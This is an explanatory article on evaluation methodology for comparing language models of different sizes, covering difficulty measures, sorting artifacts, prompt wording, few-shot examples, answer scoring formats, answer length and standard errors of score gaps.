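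Later in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that models trained to reason before answering still failed on tasks that people find easy. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, they altered well-known puzzles to make the answers trivial. The models did well on the originals but often failed on the trivial versions, apparently because they had memorized the originals. Making a question easier for people can therefore make it harder for a model if the question still resembles a famous, harder one.

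*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) presents a newer test that measures human difficulty by how many people succeed. In each of its Dutch puzzles, three clues point to one word. For example, the answer to clues describing a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession is "advocaat". Nine native speakers took part, and three of them answered each of the 200 test puzzles. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that models solved, grouped by how many of the three people solved them.

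| Model | None (43 puzzles) | One (47) | Two (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.0 | 16.3 | 14.8 | 23.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.8 | 32.3 | 29.6 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2 | 72.0 | 82.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored far above the human average on this task with its reasoning at the maximum setting. It solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles that none of the three people solved, but failed on about one in twenty of the puzzles that all three solved.

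Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters scored 32 points higher than the 4-billion version on the puzzles that people found easiest, and 16 points higher on the hardest. This larger gain on the easiest puzzles is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues reported. But the two GPT-5.6 models, whose sizes are not public, differ by only 2 points on the easiest puzzles and by 9 on the hardest. Both comparisons use the same questions and the same measure of difficulty, so the models must account for the opposite patterns.

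### Where people and models disagree

On average, how hard people find questions is a useful guide to how hard models find them, but it can fail badly on individual questions. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examines puzzles that require finding words that meet spelling rules. More than 80 percent of people found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", while models missed them more than 92 percent of the time. Models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the two kinds of agreement were calculated at different levels of detail.

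*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) found no relationship between how hard a question is for people to grade and how hard it is for language models. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which models graded children's short written answers to ten questions. The difficulty of a question for people, measured by how often human graders disagreed, had no observed effect on how well the models did, and some questions that were among the easiest for people to grade were among the hardest for models. With only ten questions, the data could hide a modest relationship, but labeling these tasks simple or hard by human difficulty would have been little help in predicting how well the models did.

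Human ratings have the advantage of staying the same when models improve. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes attempts to read a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. Ratings based on human data were easy to recover and became easier as the model trained on mathematics, while ratings based on other models' performance were harder to recover and became harder still as the model improved. But according to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), models with stronger reasoning solve more of the problems that people find hard, so human ratings become less useful for predicting where those models will fail.

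A human measure of difficulty suits a claim about what users can expect, such as "the larger model is no safer on questions that look easy". Researchers usually measure difficulty by model errors when the claim is about which questions are hard for models.

### Difficulty from model errors

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam benchmark by how well 56 models from many families answered them. They wanted to explain why accuracy on some tests hardly changes as training compute grows and then rises sharply past a threshold.

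Accuracy records only whether an answer is right, so Wu and Lo used a finer score. For each question, let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct option, as a share of the probability it gives to all the listed options together. The score for that question is

−(1 − p)²

A model that is certain of the right answer scores 0, and one that is certain of a wrong answer scores −1. A model that divides its probability equally among four options has p = 0.25 and scores about −0.56. The difficulty of a question q is the average of these scores over the L models below the threshold:

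D(q) = −(1/L) × Σ (1 − p)²

A higher D means an easier question. Wu and Lo chose the threshold by looking at where accuracy starts to climb, which for MMLU is about 3.2 × 10²² operations of training compute. Llama-2-7B used about 8.4 × 10²², more than twice as much as any model used to measure a question's difficulty.

Wu and Lo divided the questions into ten groups. Among models below the threshold, scores on the easiest questions rose with compute and then fell (an inverted U), while scores on the hardest questions fell and then began to recover (a U). These opposite trends roughly canceled out, which kept the overall average flat. Above the threshold, scores rose on both easy and hard questions. The same analysis gave broadly similar patterns on five other tests.

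If the trends are real, a researcher who compared two models below the threshold could find that the one with more compute did worse on easy questions, or worse on hard ones, depending on which part of the curve they fell on. Wu and Lo suggest that small models overfit on easy questions, and that misleading wording leads somewhat larger models to choose wrong answers on hard questions.

But their examples raise doubts about what "easy" means. One question from the easiest group, which few people could answer, asks roughly how many Americans favored the Social Security Act in 1935. The options are 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent, and the smaller models gave them average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, in that order. The models may have learned the poll result in training, but a general preference for large numbers or for the first option would produce much the same figures. The question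 counts as easy because small models gave the right answer the highest probability, whatever the reason.

### Sorting questions by the scores under study

Wu and Lo used the same small models to sort the questions and to plot the trends below the threshold. This can create differences that have nothing to do with difficulty.

Suppose that a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model each have a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly. If a researcher defines the hard questions as those the 13-billion-parameter model got wrong, that model scores zero on them by definition, while the smaller one scores about 50 percent. The smaller model then appears much better on hard questions, even though the two models are equally good.

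Using more models weakens the effect but does not remove it. Suppose 30 models guess independently on questions with four options, so that no question is harder than any other. If a researcher sorts the questions into ten groups by how many models got them right, the models average about 39 percent on the group ranked easiest and 12 percent on the group ranked hardest. A new model that also guesses, and was not used in the sorting, would get about 25 percent on both.

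Sorting can also produce curves like those that Wu and Lo found. A model that gives every option nearly equal probability scores close to −0.56 on every question, so it does about equally well on the questions labeled easy and hard. A model that strongly favors one option without knowing the answer scores high on some questions and low on others. Because its scores vary more, it also has more influence on the sorting. The questions it guesses correctly tend to end up in the easy group, and the ones it gets wrong in the hard group. If models become more confident and then less confident as their compute grows, scores on the easy group will rise and then fall, scores on the hard group will fall and then rise, and the average may barely change.

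Wu and Lo list the probabilities that three small Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order, gave on six easy and six hard questions. The model with 70 million parameters gave its preferred option an average probability of 0.44, the one with 160 million 0.57, and the one with 1 billion only 0.33, not far above an equal split. The 160-million-parameter model preferred the right answer on all six easy questions and a wrong answer on all six hard ones. Changes in confidence would be enough to explain the trends in these examples, but the evidence is not conclusive because Wu and Lo picked the questions to illustrate those trends.

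Sorting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models above the threshold were not used to sort the questions, and they kept improving on the easy group, where sorting would have made newly added models look worse. When Wu and Lo repeated the analysis with plain accuracy, scores on the hardest group stayed near zero, lower than independent guessing would usually produce even after sorting. The small models must have shared some wrong preferences, whether for misleading options or for particular answer positions.

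Wu and Lo also found no such curves on ARC and HellaSwag, where performance improves steadily with scale, so sorting does not always create them. Sorting could still have created the MMLU result, because small models already have some skill on ARC and HellaSwag, and real differences between questions would then outweigh luck.

The straightforward check is to sort the questions using half of the small models and plot the trends for the other half, keeping models from the same family in the same half. If the curves remain, luck did not create them. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) partly separates the models in this way. It uses small models' failures to select 1,617 hard logic questions and finds that large reasoning models struggle with them too. Because the large models had no part in the selection, luck in the selection cannot explain their low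 scores. The selection lowers the small models' scores, however, so comparing small and large models on these questions would exaggerate the benefit of size.

### Scoring models and questions together

Counting errors treats every model's failure alike, although a failure by a strong model says more about a question than a failure by a weak one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, take this into account by scoring questions and models together. They tested 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks, and calculated two quantities:

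- A model's competency is the sum, over the questions it solved, of each question's difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it.
- A question's difficulty is the sum, over the models that failed it, of each model's competency divided by the number of questions that model failed.

Each quantity depends on the other, so the calculation starts from rough values and repeats until they settle. A small constant added at each step ensures that they do.

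Twenty people then judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. After a step that resolved near-ties, the method agreed with the majority on 90 percent of pairs. Counting how many models failed each question agreed with the majority on 62.9 percent. Agreement with individual people was much lower, ranging from 37 to 74 percent among those whose figures appear in the main results, so people disagreed about which questions were harder.

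The choice of models matters more than one would guess from this headline figure. With only large models in the pool, the method rated 58 percent of the questions as overly easy. With only small or only medium models, it rated over 30 percent as impossible. Agreement with the human majority fell to between 38.6 and 64.3 percent for pools containing only one size of model. "Hard" here means hard for a particular group of models, and if that group is too strong or too weak, the method cannot rank large blocks of questions by difficulty.

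Zhang and colleagues also report "hard-question accuracy" of 11.1, 15.7 and 15.6 percent for Llama models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. These figures are the share of each model's correct answers that were on hard questions, so they don't show that the largest model did worst on hard questions. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 51.2 percent of all questions correctly, so its correct answers on hard questions make up about 5.7 percent of the whole test, compared with 3.3 and 1.6 percent for the 3- and 1-billion-parameter models. The largest model solved the most hard questions, and its share is lower only because it also solved so many easier ones.

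Weighting questions by difficulty can also change how models rank. Qwen2-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, ranks above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite on competency, though it answered only 20.2 percent of questions correctly and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite answered 30.5 percent. Its higher rank may reflect real strength on hard questions, or it may come from guessing. Many of the questions are multiple choice, so a weak model will sometimes guess correctly where strong models fail, and the method gives a lot of credit for those answers.

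### What a single scale of ability predicts

Educational testing has a simpler way to relate ability and difficulty, which Zhang and colleagues used as one of their comparisons. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50 percent. It approaches 100 percent for much easier questions and zero for much harder ones. The table compares a smaller model with ability 0 and a larger one with ability 1.

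| Difficulty b | Smaller model | Larger model | Lead in points | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 3 | 62% |
| −1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24 | 39% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15 | 17% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 3 | 3% |

The larger model's advantage in ability is the same in every row, but its lead in percentage points is greatest on medium-difficulty questions. The lead almost disappears on very easy and very hard questions because both models get nearly all the very easy ones right and nearly all the very hard ones wrong. A small lead on hard questions is therefore not evidence that extra parameters have stopped helping.

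Even for the same two models, the kind of question on which size helps most also depends on how the result is reported. Size seems to help most on middling questions when the gain is given in percentage points. It helps most on easy questions when measured by the share of errors avoided, and on hard questions when measured by the ratio of correct answers, since the larger model gets 2.6 times as many of those right.

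This explains why the Gemma and GPT-5.6 models gained in different places on the same Dutch puzzles. The Gemma models fail on most of the puzzles, so even those that every person solved are moderately hard for them, and size adds the most points there. The GPT-5.6 models solve nearly all of those, so they have more room to improve on the harder puzzles. Comparing the odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one, is a better test of whether size matters more on some questions. In the formula, the larger model's odds are the same multiple of the smaller one's at every difficulty. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's odds are 5.1, 2.6, 4.1 and 4.1 times those of the 4-billion-parameter model, from the hardest puzzles to the easiest. These multiples show no steady trend, although the larger model's lead in points doubles over the same range.

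The formula never predicts a reversal, because a higher θ gives a higher P at every value of b. This remains true if some questions separate strong and weak models more sharply than others, as long as greater ability always helps, and if guessing sets a minimum expected score. A smaller model can still score higher by luck in a particular sample. But if it consistently does better on the same questions, a single scale of ability is not enough to describe the two models. The questions must also measure at least one other thing, on which the smaller model is better. This could be the ability to resist a misleading cue, or simply writing the label on the first line, which probably affected the Llama-2 scores on argument tasks.

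### Medical tests of different difficulty

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) report results that fit the first part of this prediction. They tested 61 models, grouped by size from tiny to large, on up to 30 medical benchmarks. Larger models usually did better. The table gives average scores for the largest and smallest groups of open models on three tests.

| Test | Large models | Tiny models | Lead in points | Ratio of odds |
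|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (questions about long patient records) | 87% | 57 to 70% | 17 to 30 | 3 to 5 |
| MedConceptsQA Easy (medical codes) | 94.5% | 41.4% | 53 | 24 |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level medicine) | about 29% | about 15% | 14 | 2 |

LongHealth is among the easiest tests in the collection by average score, and MedXpertQA is the hardest of those whose answers a program can check. MedConceptsQA is in the middle tier, although this version has "Easy" in its name. Warner and colleagues conclude that size matters most on tasks within current models' abilities and brings diminishing returns on extremely difficult ones.

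Medium difficulty can explain only part of the 53-point lead. If a single scale of ability explained everything, the odds ratio would be about the same on all three tests, but it is far higher for medical codes. The kind of task probably matters as well as its difficulty, since knowing what thousands of codes stand for depends on recalling many specific facts, and larger models may store more of them. The figures are also averages over models from different families with different training, so they do not isolate the effect of size. For example, Qwen3 14B Thinking did better overall than the average model in the next size group up.

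### Choosing the measure before seeing the scores

There are many reasonable measures of difficulty, so a researcher who tries several after seeing the results can probably find one that makes size look important on hard questions and another that makes it look irrelevant. The safest rule is to choose a measure that fits the claim, and to write down both the measure and the line between simple and hard before looking at the scores of the models being compared.

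For a claim about what users should expect, difficulty should be measured by human ratings or human success on the same questions. For a claim about which questions are hard for models, it should be measured by the errors of a varied group of models that excludes the ones being compared and their close relatives. The number of labels is a suitable measure only for a claim about the number of labels. Where possible, scores should be shown across the whole range of difficulty rather than for two groups of questions. If a lead is small at both ends of the range and large in the middle, it can appear larger on the simple questions or on the hard ones, depending on where the questions are divided.

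For the argument tasks, people could rate how hard each sentence is, or a researcher could sort the sentences by the errors of models other than the five Flan and Llama-2 models. The researcher could then check whether the larger model's lead shrinks on the harder sentences, and whether it ever reverses, with the smaller model doing better.

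## Matching training, prompts and answer formats before comparing sizes

Sorting questions by difficulty helps show how size affects capability only if all the models are tested under the same conditions. The conditions that most often differ are tuning, prompt wording, the number of worked examples in the prompt, how a program reads the answers, and answer length. Any of these can change a score by more than the score gap between neighboring model sizes, and some affect small and large models differently.

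### Tuning

A small model with instruction tuning can beat a large one without it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of its outputs, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The two models share an architecture, so the extra training outweighed a more than hundredfold difference in size. The raters judged answers to the kind of requests that OpenAI's customers sent, and the result may not carry over to other tests. The extra training lowered scores on some standard benchmarks, including SQuAD (reading comprehension) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation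 of a passage).

The same tuning can help models of one size and hurt models of another, so giving it to both does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the first Flan study, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned models of five sizes on about 40 tasks and tested them on other kinds of tasks. Tuning raised the scores of the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered the scores of those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks might have used up the small models' capacity.

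Later work did not support a limit anywhere near 8 billion parameters. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports that scores on MMLU, which was not a tuning task, kept rising with the number of tuning tasks for every T5 model except the smallest. Chung et al. (2024), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, found that the Flan-T5 models performed well even compared with PaLM 62B, which has more than five times as many parameters as the largest Flan-T5 model.

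Two tuned models can still differ in how much training they have had on a particular kind of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) addresses this by giving every model the same brief training before the test. The method first rewards the model for answering one sample question correctly, which teaches it the format. It then trains the model on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key, treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct.

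Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B tuned for mathematical reasoning scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task. But their method is reinforcement learning, which several of the tuned versions had already undergone, so it may also have taught the base model some real skill.

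If a larger model scores below a smaller one because the two were tuned differently, the larger model will usually give many invalid answers, and its score will rise sharply once the prompt includes an example or two.

### Prompt wording

Small changes in a prompt's phrasing can greatly change a model's benchmark scores. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template around a question (fixed instructions and markers such as "Answer:") typically affects the scores a model gives to possible next tokens more than the question does. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompt changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

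Larger models are often less sensitive to changes in prompt format. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They estimated how strongly each combination of words in a question pushed the model towards or away from the right answer, and measured how much these effects changed between templates. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (the maximum), the models ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

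Within a series, larger models were less sensitive to the template. Instruction-tuned models were almost always less sensitive than base models, and dense models were generally less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, even with similar active parameter counts. However, the effects of individual word combinations often changed when the model's answer did not, so a high sensitivity score does not necessarily mean unstable accuracy.

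Studies of scores and answers give a less consistent picture:

- For the Llama-2 Chat models, the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly between 7 and 70 billion parameters, from 0.133 to 0.156, according to results that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites. The 70-billion model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, and its worst scored only 9.4 percent.
- *Promptception* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, reports that a 1-billion-parameter model was highly sensitive to wording, while models with 8 and 38 billion were about equally sensitive.
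- *SyPS* (2026) measured how far social cues in the prompt sway a model towards agreeing with the user. The largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, was the least affected, but models with 7 to 14 billion differed widely among themselves.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure. For each of 541 instructions, a model got credit only if it followed all ten closely related versions. Scores were lower than ordinary accuracy on the original instructions by 61.8 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and by 18.3 percent for GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models.

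Part of this drop comes from the measure, which requires a model to follow all ten versions of an instruction. GPT-5 followed 95.9 percent of the original instructions. If it had the same chance on every version and its failures were independent, it would follow all ten 66 percent of the time. The actual figure was about 78 percent, so its failures must have clustered on certain instructions. GPT-5's size, like GPT-4's, is undisclosed, so comparing it with Qwen3-0.6B gives weak evidence about the effect of parameter count.

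A reversal that depends on wording will appear under some prompts but not others. Researchers can check by giving both models the same set of prompts and reporting the larger model's lead under each one. Averaging each model's scores across prompts would hide cases where which model is ahead changes from prompt to prompt.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Larger models usually gain more from worked examples. In 2020, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's few-shot scores rose faster with model size than its zero-shot scores. On the argument tasks, examples likewise helped Llama-2-13B but not Llama-2-7B.

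Published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, show the same pattern. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected these scores from several sources. In one source, which gave no examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 45.9 percent and Llama-2-13B scored 49.4. In another, which gave 25 examples, they scored 53.1 and 59.4, so the larger model's lead grew from 3.5 to 6.3 points. Comparing the smaller model's score with 25 examples to the larger model's score with none would misleadingly put the smaller model ahead by almost 4 points. The two sources may also have differed in other details of the prompt, so the number of examples may not account for the whole change.

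Examples help partly by showing what an answer should look like. Wei and colleagues found that examples helped most on tasks with long or varied outputs, such as translation, and made scores vary less between prompt templates. In most of the models Qin and colleagues tested, the first example reduced sensitivity to the template more than any later one. A zero-shot test therefore partly measures how well a model can infer the required format, and one example removes much of that difficulty.

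The choice of examples in the prompt matters too. Gu and colleagues recommend giving every model the same five hand-picked examples, with the correct answers spread across the labels. A random draw could produce a prompt in which four of the five answers are "A".

A mismatch in the number of prompt examples is hard to detect from the scores alone, because both models may score well above chance. The only safeguard is to check how many examples each model was given. If the models rank differently with zero examples than with five, both results belong in the report.

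### How a program reads the answers

A program can score a multiple-choice question in two main ways. It can let the model write an answer and search the text for a label such as "B", or it can look up the probability the model gives each option and take the most probable one as the answer.

Scoring by probability always selects one of the allowed options, so a model with no relevant skill scores at about chance. Generated text may contain no valid label, and it then usually counts as wrong. Accuracy far below chance, as with the Llama-2 models on argument tasks, therefore suggests invalid answers.

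If v is the share of valid answers and r is the share of those that are correct, then

accuracy = v × r.

Suppose a smaller model gives valid answers to 95 percent of the questions and gets 60 percent of those right, while a larger model gives valid answers to 70 percent and gets 75 percent of those right. Their accuracies over all questions are 57 and 52.5 percent, so the smaller model ranks first even though the larger one is right more often when its answer is valid. Comparing accuracy on valid answers alone could also be unfair, because the larger model may have given valid answers mainly to the easier questions. If every invalid answer were correct apart from its format, the larger model's accuracy would be 82.5 percent and the smaller one's 62. Without the shares of invalid answers, a reader cannot tell whether the ranking would hold.

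Scoring by probability avoids invalid answers but has its own complications. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) distinguishes three versions:

- In symbol scoring, the prompt lists the options, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters.
- In cloze scoring, the prompt does not list the options. The program adds each one to the question in turn and compares the probabilities of their full text.
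- Hybrid scoring lists the options in the prompt, as symbol scoring does, but compares the probabilities of their full text.

Comparing full text favors short options, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A two-token option with a probability of 0.3 per token gets 0.09, while a six-token option with 0.5 per token gets only about 0.016. Programs often correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters, n:

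score = ln P(option | question) / n

If n is the number of tokens, the two options score −1.20 and −0.69, so the longer one scores higher. Another correction divides an option's probability by its probability without the question. This offsets a model's general tendency to give common phrases high probability.

Whether a test uses answer letters or the full text of the answers affects small and large models differently. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters both ways. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter, but above chance when the program compared the probabilities they gave to the text of each option. They had learned some of the answers but could not yet link an answer to its letter. The stronger models did better with letters. Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 93.7 percent with letters and 69.0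 percent with option text.

OLMo-7B-0424 learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter partway through training. For about the first 400 billion training tokens, its MMLU score was at chance when it answered by letter, but already informative when it was scored on the text of the options. Its letter score then rose and overtook its option-text score.

The answer format can change how much size seems to matter. On ARC-Challenge with 25 examples in the prompt, Llama-2-13B led Llama-2-7B by 6.3 points in published scores based on option text and by 13.9 points (67.6 percent to 53.7 percent) in those based on option letters.

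Neither format is better for every task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 newer models on eight benchmarks, with no examples in the prompts. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | By letter | By option text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | science questions | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 63.6 | 40.1 |
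| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | continuing a passage | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | handling everyday objects | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | what an ambiguous phrase refers to | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Answering with a letter suits questions that require comparing the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". Answering with the option's text suits tasks in which the right answer continues the passage, which is close to what the models learned in pretraining. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps between the two formats, but the weaker format often still produced lower scores even with ten examples.

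Gu and colleagues score every model in both answer formats and keep the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this rule for the OLMo 2 models. This rule prevents a small base model from failing only because of the format, but the scores of two models being compared may then come from different formats. Publishing both scores for each model lets readers compare models in the same format.

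A second model can also judge whether each answer means the same as the correct one. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models and 12 prompt templates. When ARC-Challenge was scored by option probability, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template. With a judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The templates also ranked four open models more consistently, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

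Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Their results support this for ARC-Challenge, but wording still had some effect on the answers themselves. People checked a sample of answers and found that correctness stayed the same across all 12 templates for 73 percent of ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52 percent of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On GPQA, the correlation between the open models' rankings reached only 0.50 even with a judge. The four open models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether a judge changes the gap between small and large models.

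### Answer length

Even when a program reads every answer correctly, smaller models may score higher if larger models write longer answers and make mistakes along the way. Hakim (2026) proposes in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that this is the main reason smaller models sometimes outscore larger ones on ordinary benchmarks.

Hakim tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 items from five benchmarks. He compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with those of at least 70 billion. The large models did better on 715 items and the small ones on 115, or 7.7 percent of the total. On those 115 items, the small models led by an average of 28.4 points.

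Hakim then gave the 115 items to three small and four large models, using three kinds of prompt. The ordinary prompt set no length limit. The brief prompt called for a short response, such as a solution in under 50 words or an answer letter with one sentence of explanation. The direct prompt called for the answer alone.

With the ordinary prompt, the small models scored 84.4 percent and the large ones 40.2 percent. With the brief prompt, the large models' median answer fell from 197 tokens to 78 and their accuracy rose to 66.5 percent, while the small models' accuracy fell to 81.3 percent. The large models scored 61.7 percent with the direct prompt, lower than with the brief one, so some written reasoning seems to have helped them.

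The table shows how many points the small models led by. A minus sign means that the large models led.

| Benchmark | Items | Ordinary prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
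| All | 115 | 44.2 | 14.8 |

Hakim concludes that ordinary prompts hide large models' superior abilities. The results show that changing the prompt can remove most of a reversal, but they are weaker evidence that long answers caused it.

Hakim chose the items because small models outperformed large ones on them, so that lead would probably have shrunk somewhat under any new wording. Testing a reworded prompt with no length limit would have shown by how much. Hakim also did not test the brief prompt on the other 1,370 items, where it might have lowered the large models' scores.

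The two reversals rest on very few items. GSM8K contributed 13, so the large models' new lead of 7.7 points is worth one item.

Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below Hakim's cut-off of 70 billion, and the 67-billion model is listed as a base model. Hakim acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they showed the problem strongly, and treats the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

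For ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-STEM, the brief prompt also asks for a letter, while the ordinary prompt is just the question followed by "Answer:". The scoring program marks an answer wrong if it finds no letter. A large model that explained the right answer without naming its letter would therefore fail under the ordinary prompt and pass under the brief one, whatever the length of its answer.

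Two of the results fit this explanation. BoolQ is the only benchmark on which the brief prompt did not narrow the gap, and both of its prompts call for a "Yes" or "No" answer. Hakim attributes this result to the questions needing longer reasoning about the passage. On ARC-Easy, the small models led by 71.4 points with the ordinary prompt, so the large models scored at most 28.6 percent, about what guessing among four options would give. Llama-3-70B scored 97.7 percent on ARC-Easy when Gu and colleagues tested it with five examples and letter scoring. Item selection accounts for some of this difference, but many of the large models' answers may also have been unreadable.

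Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5 percent correctly. This makes widespread misreading unlikely, but it does not show how many answers named no letter, or how common such answers were among the 115 items. To separate length from format, a researcher could add a fourth prompt that asks for a letter and sets no limit on length. If the large models did as well with this prompt as with the brief one, format would be the cause.

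### A checklist for comparing two sizes

- Compare two base models, or two models with the same tuning, and give the exact version of each.
- Choose several prompt wordings in advance, use all of them with both models, and report the larger model's lead under each.
- Test both models with no examples and with the same few examples, and confirm that no prompt was cut short.
- Score multiple-choice questions both by letter and by option text, and publish both results.
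- Report the share of invalid answers for each model, with accuracy over all items and over valid answers only.
- Read a sample of the answers marked wrong, especially if a score is near or below chance.
- Set the same output limit for both models, and report the median answer length and how many answers reached the limit.
- When testing the effect of brevity, keep the requested answer format the same in every prompt, and include items on which the larger model led.

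## Checking a reversal for chance and wrong labels

Even under matched test conditions, a smaller model can outscore a larger one for reasons unrelated to size. The test may, by chance, include questions that suit the smaller model, or the answer key may contain mistakes that favor it. Both explanations are most plausible when the gap in scores is small.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the draw and the score it would get on the whole supply. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly,

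SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 items and 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. About 95 percent of draws give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so a measured 50 percent is compatible with a true score from about 46 to 54 percent.

The gap between two models has a larger standard error, because both scores vary:

SE(gap) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z. If the two models were equally good, z would fall below −1.96 or above 1.96 only 5 percent of the time, and researchers conventionally call the gap statistically significant when it does. For two models near 50 percent on 500 items, the standard error of the gap is 3.2 points, so a lead has to exceed 6.2 points to be significant.

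### The Flan and Llama-2 gaps

This test, called unpaired, needs only the published scores. The table shows its results for three average leads of smaller models on the argument tasks.

| Lead | Points | Items | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B over Llama-2-13B, simple tasks | 1.9 | 3,500 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL over Flan-UL2, hard tasks | 1.2 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Flan-T5-XXL over Flan-UL2, hard tasks | 14.3 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 9.2 |

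Two equally good models would differ by as much as the Llama models do about 9 percent of the time, and by as much as Flan-T5-XL and Flan-UL2 do about 45 percent of the time. Luck in the choice of items can't explain Flan-T5-XXL's lead.

The calculation treats the items as independent, but sentences about the same debate topic may be easy or hard together. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage. The calculation also leaves out variation between prompts.

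A claim about simple or hard tasks in general must also account for variation between datasets. The spread of a lead across datasets gives another standard error for the average lead. For the Llama models on the seven simple datasets, this standard error is 3.2 points, far more than the lead of 1.9 points. For Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 on the four hard datasets, it is 7.6 points, so the lead is only 1.9 standard errors. With only four datasets, the usual threshold rises to 3.2 standard errors. Flan-T5-XXL clearly beats Flan-UL2 on these datasets with these prompts, but the results don't establish that it would do so on other hard argument tasks.

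The smaller Llama model's average lead comes entirely from IBM Evidence, where its lead has a z of 6.7, far too large to be chance. The larger model's lead on the other six simple datasets has a z of only 1.0.

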